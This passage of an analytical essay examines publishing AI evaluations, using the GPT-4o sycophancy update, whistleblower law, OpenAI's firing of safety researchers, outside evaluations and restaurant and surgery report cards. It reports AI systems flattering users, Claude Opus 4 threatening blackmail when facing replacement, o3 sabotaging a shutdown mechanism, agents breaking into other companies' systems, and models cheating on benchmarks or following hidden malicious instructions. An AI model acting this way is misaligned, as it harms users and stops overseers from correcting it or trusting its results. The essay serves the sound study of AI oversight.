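Scale AI had made those tasks public, which allowed OpenAI to examine them. The best score on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise was probably real progress, but Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records. Publishing the tasks helped expose their faults, but it may also have helped developers train for the test.

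In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the test. A company could publish nearly all of this for its own tests while keeping the current items secret.

### Fingerprinting a secret test

A company can also prove later that it has not altered a secret test by publishing a cryptographic hash of it before launch. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and there is no publicly known practical way to recover the file from the code. *AusClinBench* lists the lack of a published hash or canary string among its limitations.

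For the flattery test, the procedure could work like this:

1. Before testing the chatbot, the company saves each of the 200 conversations in a separate file, with its grading note. It does the same for the rubric, the grader's code and the launch threshold.
2. It adds a long random string to each file, so that nobody can guess the contents and confirm the guess by calculating the code.
3. It publishes the list of codes with an independent timestamp.
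4. A random draw that the company does not control, such as a later public lottery, selects 20 conversations.
5. The company publishes those 20 files, including their random strings, and anyone can check that the codes match.
6. When it retires the test, it publishes the rest, and readers check them in the same way.

This would expose a company that loosened its rubric after seeing the results, a change that cut the failure rate from 6% to 2.5% in the earlier example. It would also prevent the company from picking flattering samples, because the company would have to commit to all 200 conversations before it knew which would be drawn. An auditor with access to the secret files could check the codes much sooner than the public could.

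A fingerprint doesn't show whether the conversations are realistic, whether the company trained on them, or whether it reported the score honestly. A company could also publish fingerprints for ten different tests and later reveal only the one its chatbot passed. To prevent that, it would have to register every test it planned to use for the launch decision and eventually report every result.

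## What published evaluations would make product managers and engineers answer for

A published fingerprint can prove that a company did not change its rubric or threshold after seeing the results, but not who chose them or why. Those choices matter because some teams treat their tests as the definition of the product. OpenAI puts this idea mildly when it compares evals to product requirement documents (PRDs). Ankur Goyal, whose company Braintrust sells evaluation software, gave a stronger version to the podcaster Aakash in *Evals are the new PRD*. Goyal thinks managers used to write requirements that nobody really followed, whereas engineers can run an eval and see whether their software meets it. In a blog post also titled *Evals Are the New PRD*, the manager tells engineers, "Here is the eval. Make this number go up."

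If engineers do work this way, whoever writes the tests largely decides what the product is for. A company that published its tests would therefore disclose product decisions as well as measurements, and outsiders could ask who made those decisions.

### Decisions inside a rubric

An engineer may be making these decisions instead of the product manager. tianpan.co's *Your Eval Rubric Is the Real Product Spec* describes a manager who writes a paragraph saying that an assistant should be helpful, accurate and concise, and should never make customers feel rushed. An engineer turns the paragraph into 47 weighted criteria for an AI grader. Six months later, the company uses the grader's score to decide every release, and the manager has never read the criteria.

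The engineer who writes the criteria has to decide how much credit a partly good reply deserves. In the flattery test, seven of the 12 failing replies mentioned the user's mistake in passing. The chatbot scores 94% if those replies get no credit, about 95.8% if they get half credit and 97.5% if they get full credit, so even half credit would bring it within its 5% limit on failures. tianpan.co argues that most users would rather have a clearly wrong answer than a plausible one that is slightly wrong, but that engineers tend to give the plausible one partial credit because that makes grading easier.

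The engineer also has to weight the criteria. If avoiding flattery counts for 5% of the total, a chatbot that flatters every user can still score 95%. Omissions are harder to notice because the results don't show them. If no test conversation includes a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer, the company doesn't know whether its chatbot would back down.

Rubrics also tend to drift towards whatever is easy to score. If graders disagree about whether a reply makes a customer feel rushed, the engineer rewords or drops that criterion. tianpan.co suggests comparing the current rubric with the original brief, and says teams who do this almost always find a gap. That is one practitioner's impression, but the check takes very little effort, and outsiders could do it too if the company published both documents.

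Sometimes the manager knows something about a failure that the engineer does not. *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026) gives the example of Teresa Torres, whose AI coach helps people interview customers. The coach kept suggesting overly general questions, such as one about a typical morning routine. An engineer would probably have built an AI grader to detect them. Torres knew that words like "usually" and "typically" almost always indicate such questions, and a short script that searched for those words caught nearly all the questions a human reviewer did.

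OpenAI recommends that technical staff and subject experts share ownership of an eval, and warns companies not to let technical teams alone judge what serves customers best. Shared ownership probably produces better tests, but makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, even though the company had told its models not to. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update.

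The problem began in training. OpenAI improves its chat models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable replies. Memory increased flattery in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

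OpenAI then ran automated tests on the combined model, covering personality as well as subjects such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

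The least favourable evidence came from the expert testers who try each new model by hand. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for flattery, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that research was part of the launch process.

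The update had good results, but some testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the trial users had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists replies that users reported, including praise for an absurd business idea and support for a user's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

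### What outsiders could have known in advance

If OpenAI had published its launch tests before April 2025, outsiders could have spotted one of these failures fairly easily, but probably not the others.

| Step | What readers of the suite could have known | Who could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| New reward signal | Nothing, because a suite describes tests and not training | Nobody outside OpenAI |
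| Automated tests | That no launch test measured flattery | Anyone who compared the tests with OpenAI's rules for its models |
| Trial with users | That OpenAI relied on ratings, preferences and usage, if it published the design of the trial | Researchers who knew that people often prefer flattering replies |
| Expert testing | Very little, because the testers reported an impression and not a score | Only staff who heard from the testers |
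| Decision to release | Whether OpenAI had a rule for cases where testers and scores disagreed | Journalists and regulators, if OpenAI had published such a rule |
| Withdrawal | Which tests the faulty update had passed | Rivals using similar tests |

OpenAI's public rules for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. If OpenAI had published just a list of its launch tests, without any items or scores, outsiders could have seen that none of them tested for it. A critic could even have suggested a test to add, since Georgetown Law points to two public sets of flattery tests, one of them from Anthropic.

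Somebody would still have had to make the comparison, and OpenAI would have had to act on it. OpenAI's own staff had already raised the subject, and that had not led to a launch test, so an outsider's complaint might not have changed anything. If OpenAI had published its scores and nobody had complained, the scores would have made the update look better than it was.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

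After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to:

- add flattery tests to its launch process;
- treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions;
- give hands-on testing more weight, and improve its automated tests and user trials;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

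OpenAI published flattery scores for GPT-5 that August, which is good evidence that it had introduced a flattery test. But the scores do not show whether worse ones would have stopped the launch.

The evidence on the other promises is thinner. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. OpenAI later released figures on how many users showed signs of problems such as psychosis or self-harm, and how often its models responded as they should. In a follow-up that November, Georgetown Law (2025) complained that OpenAI had not detailed its method and had warned that future figures might not be comparable. Without comparable figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the problem is getting better.

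OpenAI's promises to listen to testers and to block launches over behaviour are the most relevant to April's mistake. No outsider appears to have checked whether OpenAI has kept them. To check, an outsider would need to know which launches OpenAI had delayed and when it had overruled its testers, as well as the scores.

### Who has to explain what, and to whom

OpenAI explained its mistake in unusual detail, but accountability requires more than an explanation. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a journalist, a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they only have to be possible.

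Bovens regards openness as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. OpenAI decided for itself how much to explain about GPT-4o. Georgetown Law asked who had approved the update and what the release threshold had been, but it had no power to make the company answer.

Courts can make an AI company answer for its products. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight other state lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of harming children and adults, partly by seeming agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. But these lawsuits are against the company, not the people who chose its tests.

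Accountability for individuals would mostly have to begin inside the company. Suppose the invented company releases its chatbot even though the 6% failure rate is above its 5% threshold. The people involved would have different things to explain:

| Person | What they should explain | Who could question them | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who set the threshold | Why 5% is acceptable, and whether it should be lower for users at greater risk | Executives, a safety committee or an auditor | A new threshold, or someone else setting it |
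| Engineer who wrote the grader | How often it disagrees with people, and which faults it misses | Other engineers, subject experts or an auditor | Corrections and a fresh run |
| Executive who approved the release | Why the company went ahead after a failed test | The board, a regulator or a court | A withdrawal, the loss of a bonus or job, or penalties for the company |

A published suite would help people ask specific questions. A journalist who had read the rubric could ask why unearned praise did not count as a failure, instead of asking whether the company took flattery seriously.

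### Many hands

Responsibility rarely divides as neatly as it does in that table. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands": when many people contribute to a computer system, it is hard to tell who is responsible for the harm it causes. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) argues that machine learning makes this even harder.

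With the GPT-4o update, for example, if OpenAI's diagnosis is right, the flattery came from several changes that had each looked beneficial, so no single engineer clearly caused it. Nissenbaum describes a related barrier to accountability, the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable. OpenAI was right to say that its tests will never catch everything, but it could have tested for flattery, which its own rules already discouraged. Fewer people also contributed to the decision to release the update than to its training, so responsibility for that decision should be easier to assign.

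Publishing tests could direct blame at the wrong people. The names most closely tied to a test probably belong to the engineers who wrote it, who may be fairly junior. The grader's code would not show that an executive had insisted on a launch date. After a scandal, the company could blame a faulty grader and say nothing about the decision to rely on it.

Cooper and colleagues point out that people can be accountable because of their position, even if they did not directly cause the harm. On this view, the company should publicly name the person with the authority to stop a launch and keep the names of junior staff in its internal records.

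OpenAI has named some of the people in charge of safety. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported around the time of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had put safety governance under a committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, with one-year terms for its leaders. In August 2026 the company told TNW that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). But the public can't tell from these names who approved a particular release. Because leaders change, the company would need to record the approver's name when it made the decision.

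### Owners, change logs and override records

Four practices would make these decisions easier to trace. Some version of each already exists or has supporters, but mostly for catastrophic risks or whole companies rather than individual tests of everyday behaviour.

| Practice | Already proposed or used | Only implied by the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Georgetown Law proposes making particular executives responsible for flattery | An owner for every test |
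| A public log of changes | SB 53 requires one for frameworks on catastrophic risk, and Georgetown Law proposes publishing changes to tests after a flattery problem | A routine log for every test |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | SB 53 requires published thresholds for catastrophic risk, and STREAM gives credit for setting them before the test | The same for flattery |
| Written reasons for an override | Georgetown Law proposes publishing who authorised each release, and STREAM asks about disagreements among staff | A public explanation whenever a product fails a test and the company releases it anyway |

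A named owner is probably most useful when responsible for a whole subject rather than a single test, because a test that doesn't exist has no owner. If someone at OpenAI had been responsible for flattery in April 2025, that person would have had to answer for the lack of a launch test. The owner also needs enough authority to delay a release, because otherwise the role only gives the company someone to blame.

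A change log would show readers whether a better score came from a better product or an easier test. For the flattery test, an entry might record the product manager's decision to accept passing mentions, which cut failures on the same 200 replies from 12 to 5. The legal model for this is California's SB 53, which requires a large developer that materially changes its framework for catastrophic risk to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

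Setting a threshold in advance achieves little if the company ignores it. Steve thinks some teams never enforce their thresholds because enforcing them would block a release that someone has already promised to a customer. A company could address this by reporting how often its products missed a threshold and what it did each time.

Releasing a product that misses its threshold is sometimes justified. If the current chatbot fails 15% of the flattery conversations, releasing one that fails 6% would probably help users, even if the threshold is 5%. A written record would let others judge that reasoning. It should give the score, the reason for going ahead, the name of the person who approved the release, and a date for reviewing how the decision turned out.

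An override record that covered only failed tests would have been blank in April 2025, when OpenAI overruled its testers' misgivings rather than a failing score. The record would therefore also have to include serious objections from staff. Publishing every objection immediately might make staff reluctant to write them down, so the company could show the full record to an auditor and publish a summary.

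### Easy tests, lost judgement and tools built by feel

Teams might write easier tests if they knew the public would see the results. The evidence is indirect, but tianpan.co's account suggests that rubrics can drift towards easy criteria even when private. A public score would give a team another reason to let its rubrics drift.

One safeguard is to check that the test still detects a known failure. Steve suggests putting back a fault the team has already fixed and seeing whether the score falls. OpenAI could run the withdrawn GPT-4o update through its current flattery test and publish the result. If the update passed, everyone would know the test was too easy.

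Passing the tests may also replace judgement about whether the product is good. The GPT-4o decision supports this concern, since favourable results outweighed the impressions of experienced testers. Goyal admits that software often passes an eval and is still bad, and says it is then up to the product manager to improve the eval. A better eval helps with the next version, but somebody still has to decide whether to ship the current one. Publishing the eval could make that decision harder, because a manager would have more to explain if they blocked a product that had publicly passed. OpenAI's promise to block launches over testers' concerns would give such a manager some support.

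Steve describes a different problem, "eval theatre", in which a team runs tests that never affect its decisions. The remedy is to ask for the last decision that changed because of a test, such as a delayed release or a rejected model. A company could publish the answer with its test suite. Otherwise, outsiders might spend a lot of effort examining tests that managers ignore.

Some also argue that good products don't need formal tests. A widely shared post claimed that Anthropic had built its successful coding tool, Claude Code, without evals. Goyal disputes this and argues that staff who use a tool and report its faults are also evaluating it. He says he does not know how formal Anthropic's process was. Aakash adds that Anthropic uses many coding evals when it trains the underlying models.

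Even if the claim about Claude Code is broadly right, it probably doesn't apply to most other products. Engineers who build a coding tool use it themselves all day, and they can usually check whether the code works. Goyal thinks formal tests matter more when a product's builders are further from its users, as in healthcare. The same applies to a chatbot that talks to people in distress, since its engineers can't find out how it treats those users by using it at work. A short published suite would be more worrying for that chatbot than for a coding tool, where it might mean only that the company relies on other kinds of testing.

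### Legal protection for employees

Publishing a suite would also let employees compare it with what they see at work. An engineer who knows that a company quietly changed its rubric before publishing a score can report a specific false statement instead of a general concern. How well the law protects that engineer depends largely on the kind of risk involved.

SB 53, which also sets the disclosure duties of California's AI developers, protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's disclosure rules. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate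 or correct the problem.

If an employee shows that retaliation for a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They have to send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

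LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the law. It is unclear which employees are covered, and the courts may have to decide. The law does not protect outside evaluators, nor does it protect contractors, who often do safety testing. A California Legislature bill analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors from the protections. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53, although the employee can also sue for damages.

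California's general whistleblower law also gives other employees some protection when they report a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53, to the authorities or to someone inside the company who has the power to deal with it.

Whistleblower laws give little protection to engineers who report everyday chatbot behaviour, but publishing evaluations could extend protection to some of these reports. SB 53 would not protect an engineer who reported only that a chatbot flattered people in distress, because the law does not count that as a catastrophic risk. General whistleblower law might protect the engineer if the company had published a false flattery score and the false statement broke consumer protection law.

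### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Neither SB 53 nor the general law includes outside evaluators in its list of protected recipients. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute partly about what they had told such evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Korbak says talking to METR was part of the job, and suspects the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents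 think.

Balesni says OpenAI complained about too much contact with outside safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which Balesni denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

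OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says it also found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes, but has not given details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and says it is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

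The public evidence does not settle which account is right. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, leans toward believing the researchers because of OpenAI's record in earlier disputes, but accepts that the company may have legal and practical reasons for not saying more. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against its critics.

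SB 53 might protect the researchers' internal warnings if these concerned catastrophic risk and the researchers were covered employees, but it would not directly protect what they told METR. OpenAI has explained itself to the public but is not fully accountable by Bovens's definition, because the public cannot examine its investigation, though a court could if the researchers sued.

The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Publishing test methods and rubrics would remove some of the uncertainty, because employees could discuss them with an evaluator without revealing anything confidential. They would still need written rules for transcripts, unreleased results and other information the company keeps private.

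## Whether disclosure changes what companies do

A company can publish a test and read the criticism without changing anything. The best evidence on how often companies act comes from tests that outsiders ran and published, because researchers can look for a public response to each finding.

### Responses to outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors identified 1,120 separate findings in these reports. They judged that 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

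They then looked for a response from the company, counting only specific and proportionate ones, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the response publicly and say that the finding prompted it. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They found that policymakers had made some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

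The 86% may include cases where a company fixed a fault without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the outsider. Patricia Paskov of the auditing institute AVERI told NPR that evaluations can be part of a cycle of testing and fixing before release, and fixes from that stage may never become public. The study could also overstate the influence of evaluators, since a company that credits an outside finding might already have known about the fault and planned to fix it. Telling these cases apart would require the company's internal records.

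The study is also only indirect evidence about companies publishing their own tests, because it covers outsiders' findings. It probably includes little about flattery because it relies on safety frameworks. But all of these findings were already public, and publicity alone seldom led to a traceable response.

Even when a company announces a fix, outsiders may not be able to check it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying fixes. A company that publishes a flattery test could similarly promise to answer each serious criticism by a certain date and rerun the test after any change.

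### The reaction to Claude Opus 4

Companies might also respond to criticism by publishing less. This worry came up in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, testers gave the model a role at a fictional company and access to emails showing that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When prompted to consider the long-term consequences for itself, the model often threatened to expose the affair. In another test, it alerted the authorities to what it took to be unethical use.

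Fortune reported that headlines said the model would "scheme", and that people on social media criticised Anthropic over the model's "ratting behavior". Some said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Fortune's reporter thought rivals might conclude that they should say less about their own models.

Some rivals were already disclosing less. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, and Transformer criticised both that month. Both happened before the Opus 4 report came out, so the reaction to that report cannot explain them.

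There is little sign that Anthropic became less open afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, graded eight companies and gave Anthropic the best score in every category. But a ranking does not show whether Anthropic's disclosure had improved. The company's August 2026 Risk Report is better evidence, because Anthropic volunteered bad news in it, such as the missing filters on contractors' chats.

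OpenAI did not obviously cut back on disclosure either. It published flattery scores for GPT-5 three months after the Opus 4 report, and in 2026 it disclosed that its research models had broken into other organisations' systems. But a company can drop an embarrassing test without leaving a public trace, so these examples don't rule out some loss of candour. California law has required some disclosure since January 2026, so later reports are a poor guide to what companies would disclose voluntarily.

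Withholding test results does not fully protect a company from bad headlines, because outsiders can run their own tests. Fortune noted that, within days of the Opus 4 report, the outside group Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. A company that publishes its results is still at a disadvantage if outsiders test only some of its rivals. Running the same test on several companies' products would reduce that disadvantage, because readers could see whether a behaviour was unusual.

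### Published failures as evidence in court

Companies may worry more about lawsuits than headlines. Suppose the invented company publishes its 6% failure rate, releases the chatbot despite its 5% threshold, and is sued by a user who resigned after the chatbot praised a faulty business plan. In an American negligence case, the user would generally have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. The system card would help the user show the first part because it would be evidence that the company knew about the problem.

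The usual reply is that the user's lawyers could get the results anyway through discovery, in which each side of an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other. The lawyers could also get internal messages about the decision to launch, which might do the company more damage than the published score.

This reply is largely right about cases that have reached discovery, but publication can matter earlier. A plaintiff usually has to state a plausible claim before discovery, and a published failure rate makes this easier. It may also prompt lawsuits from people who would not otherwise have connected their losses with a known fault. Courts often keep documents from discovery confidential, so later plaintiffs may not see them. Companies can also sometimes withhold tests that their lawyers commissioned for a dispute.

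Discovery also cannot produce the results of a test that nobody ran. A company that expected to publish every failure might avoid testing for flattery, which would be worse for users than testing privately. Skipping the test would still carry a legal risk, because a plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have tested for such a well-known problem. The state lawsuits over ChatGPT's agreeable manner show that a company can be sued without having published its test conversations.

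Publication can also help companies legally. A clear account of a product's faults can serve as a warning to users, and a record of careful testing can support a claim of reasonable care. American federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, although they may allow it for other purposes and state rules vary. A company that adds a test for flattery after an incident therefore takes less legal risk by announcing the test than by publishing the earlier failures. Legislators could give published evaluations similar protection, but injured users would then lose useful evidence.

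### Restaurant hygiene grades

Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure more directly in other industries. In one of the most influential studies, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie examined restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. In January 1998, two months after a television report showed dirty restaurant kitchens, the county began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows. A restaurant got an A for an inspection score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Lower-scoring restaurants got a card with the number. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results displayed this way.

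Jin and Leslie examined every inspection from 1996 to 1998, along with tax records of restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions across California. Some cities in the county made display compulsory later than others, which let the researchers compare compulsory and voluntary display. They found that:

- inspection scores rose by 5.3% where display was compulsory and 3.9% where it was voluntary, though restaurants in the second group may have expected compulsion soon;
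- revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards, but under compulsory display it rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by 1% at C-grade ones;
- hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

The hospital figures were important because inspectors might have become more generous once a low score could drive away a restaurant's customers. A fall in illness suggested that kitchens really were cleaner.

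Later evidence has weakened that finding. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added decades of illness reports. It found that a huge salmonella outbreak, linked mainly to eggs from one ranch, had hit Southern California shortly before the period Jin and Leslie studied. Illness was already falling when grading began. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

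Ho and colleagues also applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had just introduced grading. None had changed its policy, but the model estimated an effect about as large as in Los Angeles.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the decline in Los Angeles was not significantly different from that in the rest of Southern California. It was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, and they suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) thought this unlikely. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, its decline began in 1994, and any effect of the grades should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles. The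 outbreak seems to explain the decline better than the grades do.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers responded still stands. But without the finding that illness fell, it is harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more generous inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project cites some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and research that found grade inflation in San Diego. Loosening a rubric can similarly inflate an AI product's flattery score.

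Restaurant grading in New York City provides some more favourable evidence. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study in which the city's salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began, compared with the five years before. The city may have differed from the rest of the state in other ways, so the study does not prove that the grades caused the fall.

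### Report cards for heart surgery

Surgery report cards show more clearly how disclosure can go wrong. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass operations in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states also published rates for individual surgeons. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could still know things about a patient that the adjustment missed.

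*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in these two states with trends elsewhere, both for patients who had bypass operations and for everyone admitted with a heart attack. Surgeons can decline to operate on a patient, but hospitals have little control over who is admitted with a heart attack. A change among bypass patients without a similar change among heart attack patients would therefore suggest that surgeons were selecting patients.

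They found that bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, as measured by hospital use in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such change. They also became more likely to have a bypass, but the whole increase was among the less ill.

The results were worst for sicker heart attack patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the previous year. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of further heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. The report cards seemed to help direct sicker patients to teaching hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit, at least in the short run. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates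 for bypass surgery.

Earlier studies of New York had instead found large improvements in the quality of care. Dranove and colleagues object that these studies covered only patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on can fall even if more people die overall. Dranove and colleagues did not study long-run effects, and they mention anecdotal evidence that hospitals did try to improve.

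Report cards may both improve care and lead surgeons to select their patients. The Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post reviewing the research, concludes that report cards have these effects only when they are public. In a later study of Pennsylvania, *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?*, Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found that poorly rated surgeons lost patients, while highly rated ones gained none. Unrated surgeons also lost patients, which suggests that providers can sometimes lose business without a published rating.

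An AI company could select its cases by leaving difficult ones out of the test. In the earlier example, 10 of the 12 flattery failures involved 20 users who had just lost their jobs, so dropping those users would cut the failure rate from 6% to 1.1%. The company could also make the product avoid difficult users, for example by ending any conversation that mentions suicide. That is closer to what the surgeons did, and it would affect people who had never heard of the test.

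### Comparing, switching and choosing the test

The grades could influence restaurants because customers could compare them and eat elsewhere, and because restaurants did not set the criteria. AI products only partly meet these conditions.

| | Los Angeles restaurants | Bypass surgery | AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users compare? | Yes, with one scale for the whole county | Partly, with adjusted death rates that may rest on few cases | On some shared tests, but rarely on companies' own |
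| Can they switch? | Easily | Often, since most operations are not emergencies | Easily for casual users, less so for businesses and their staff |
| Can providers choose what is measured? | Mostly not | Not the measure, but they can choose patients | Largely, when they write the tests |

The G7 countries run a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process. Brookings found that the scheme's flexible format made it easier for different kinds of organisation to take part but made their reports harder to compare. Participants did benefit internally, so a disclosure scheme can be useful to companies even if few outsiders read the reports.

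Comparison is much easier when outsiders run the same tests on many models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to score well in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google did much better at resisting hidden malicious instructions. Attackers compromised its Gemini 4 Argon model within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for one of Nvidia's models.

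No single letter grade could sum up results like these for every user. A business that lets an AI agent read strangers' emails should care a lot about hidden instructions, while someone who uses a chatbot to talk about a divorce probably cares more about its manner. Stanford GSB (2005) reported a similar warning from Leslie about extending restaurant-style grades to health insurers. Some customers want the cheapest insurer and others the best care, and insurers might chase the grade even where its criteria did not suit them.

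People who choose their own app can switch easily, though they may lose the history and preferences stored in the old one. An employee usually has to use whatever the employer bought, and a company that has built a product on one model has to retest it before moving to another. But business buyers have a strong reason to read evaluation results, because they are responsible for what they offer their own customers.

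Users may not want to switch away from a product that flatters them. Diners want to avoid food poisoning, but trial users seemed to like OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. Publishing a flattery score might therefore have little effect on sales, or even attract some users to the worse product. Pressure to improve would then have to come from regulators, employers, parents or the company's own staff.

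Developers have the most control over what is measured. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Some outside evaluators received funding from the developers whose models they helped evaluate. Companies can also decline to answer outsiders' questions. The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies on matters such as whistleblowing and testing before release for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, but four of the nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

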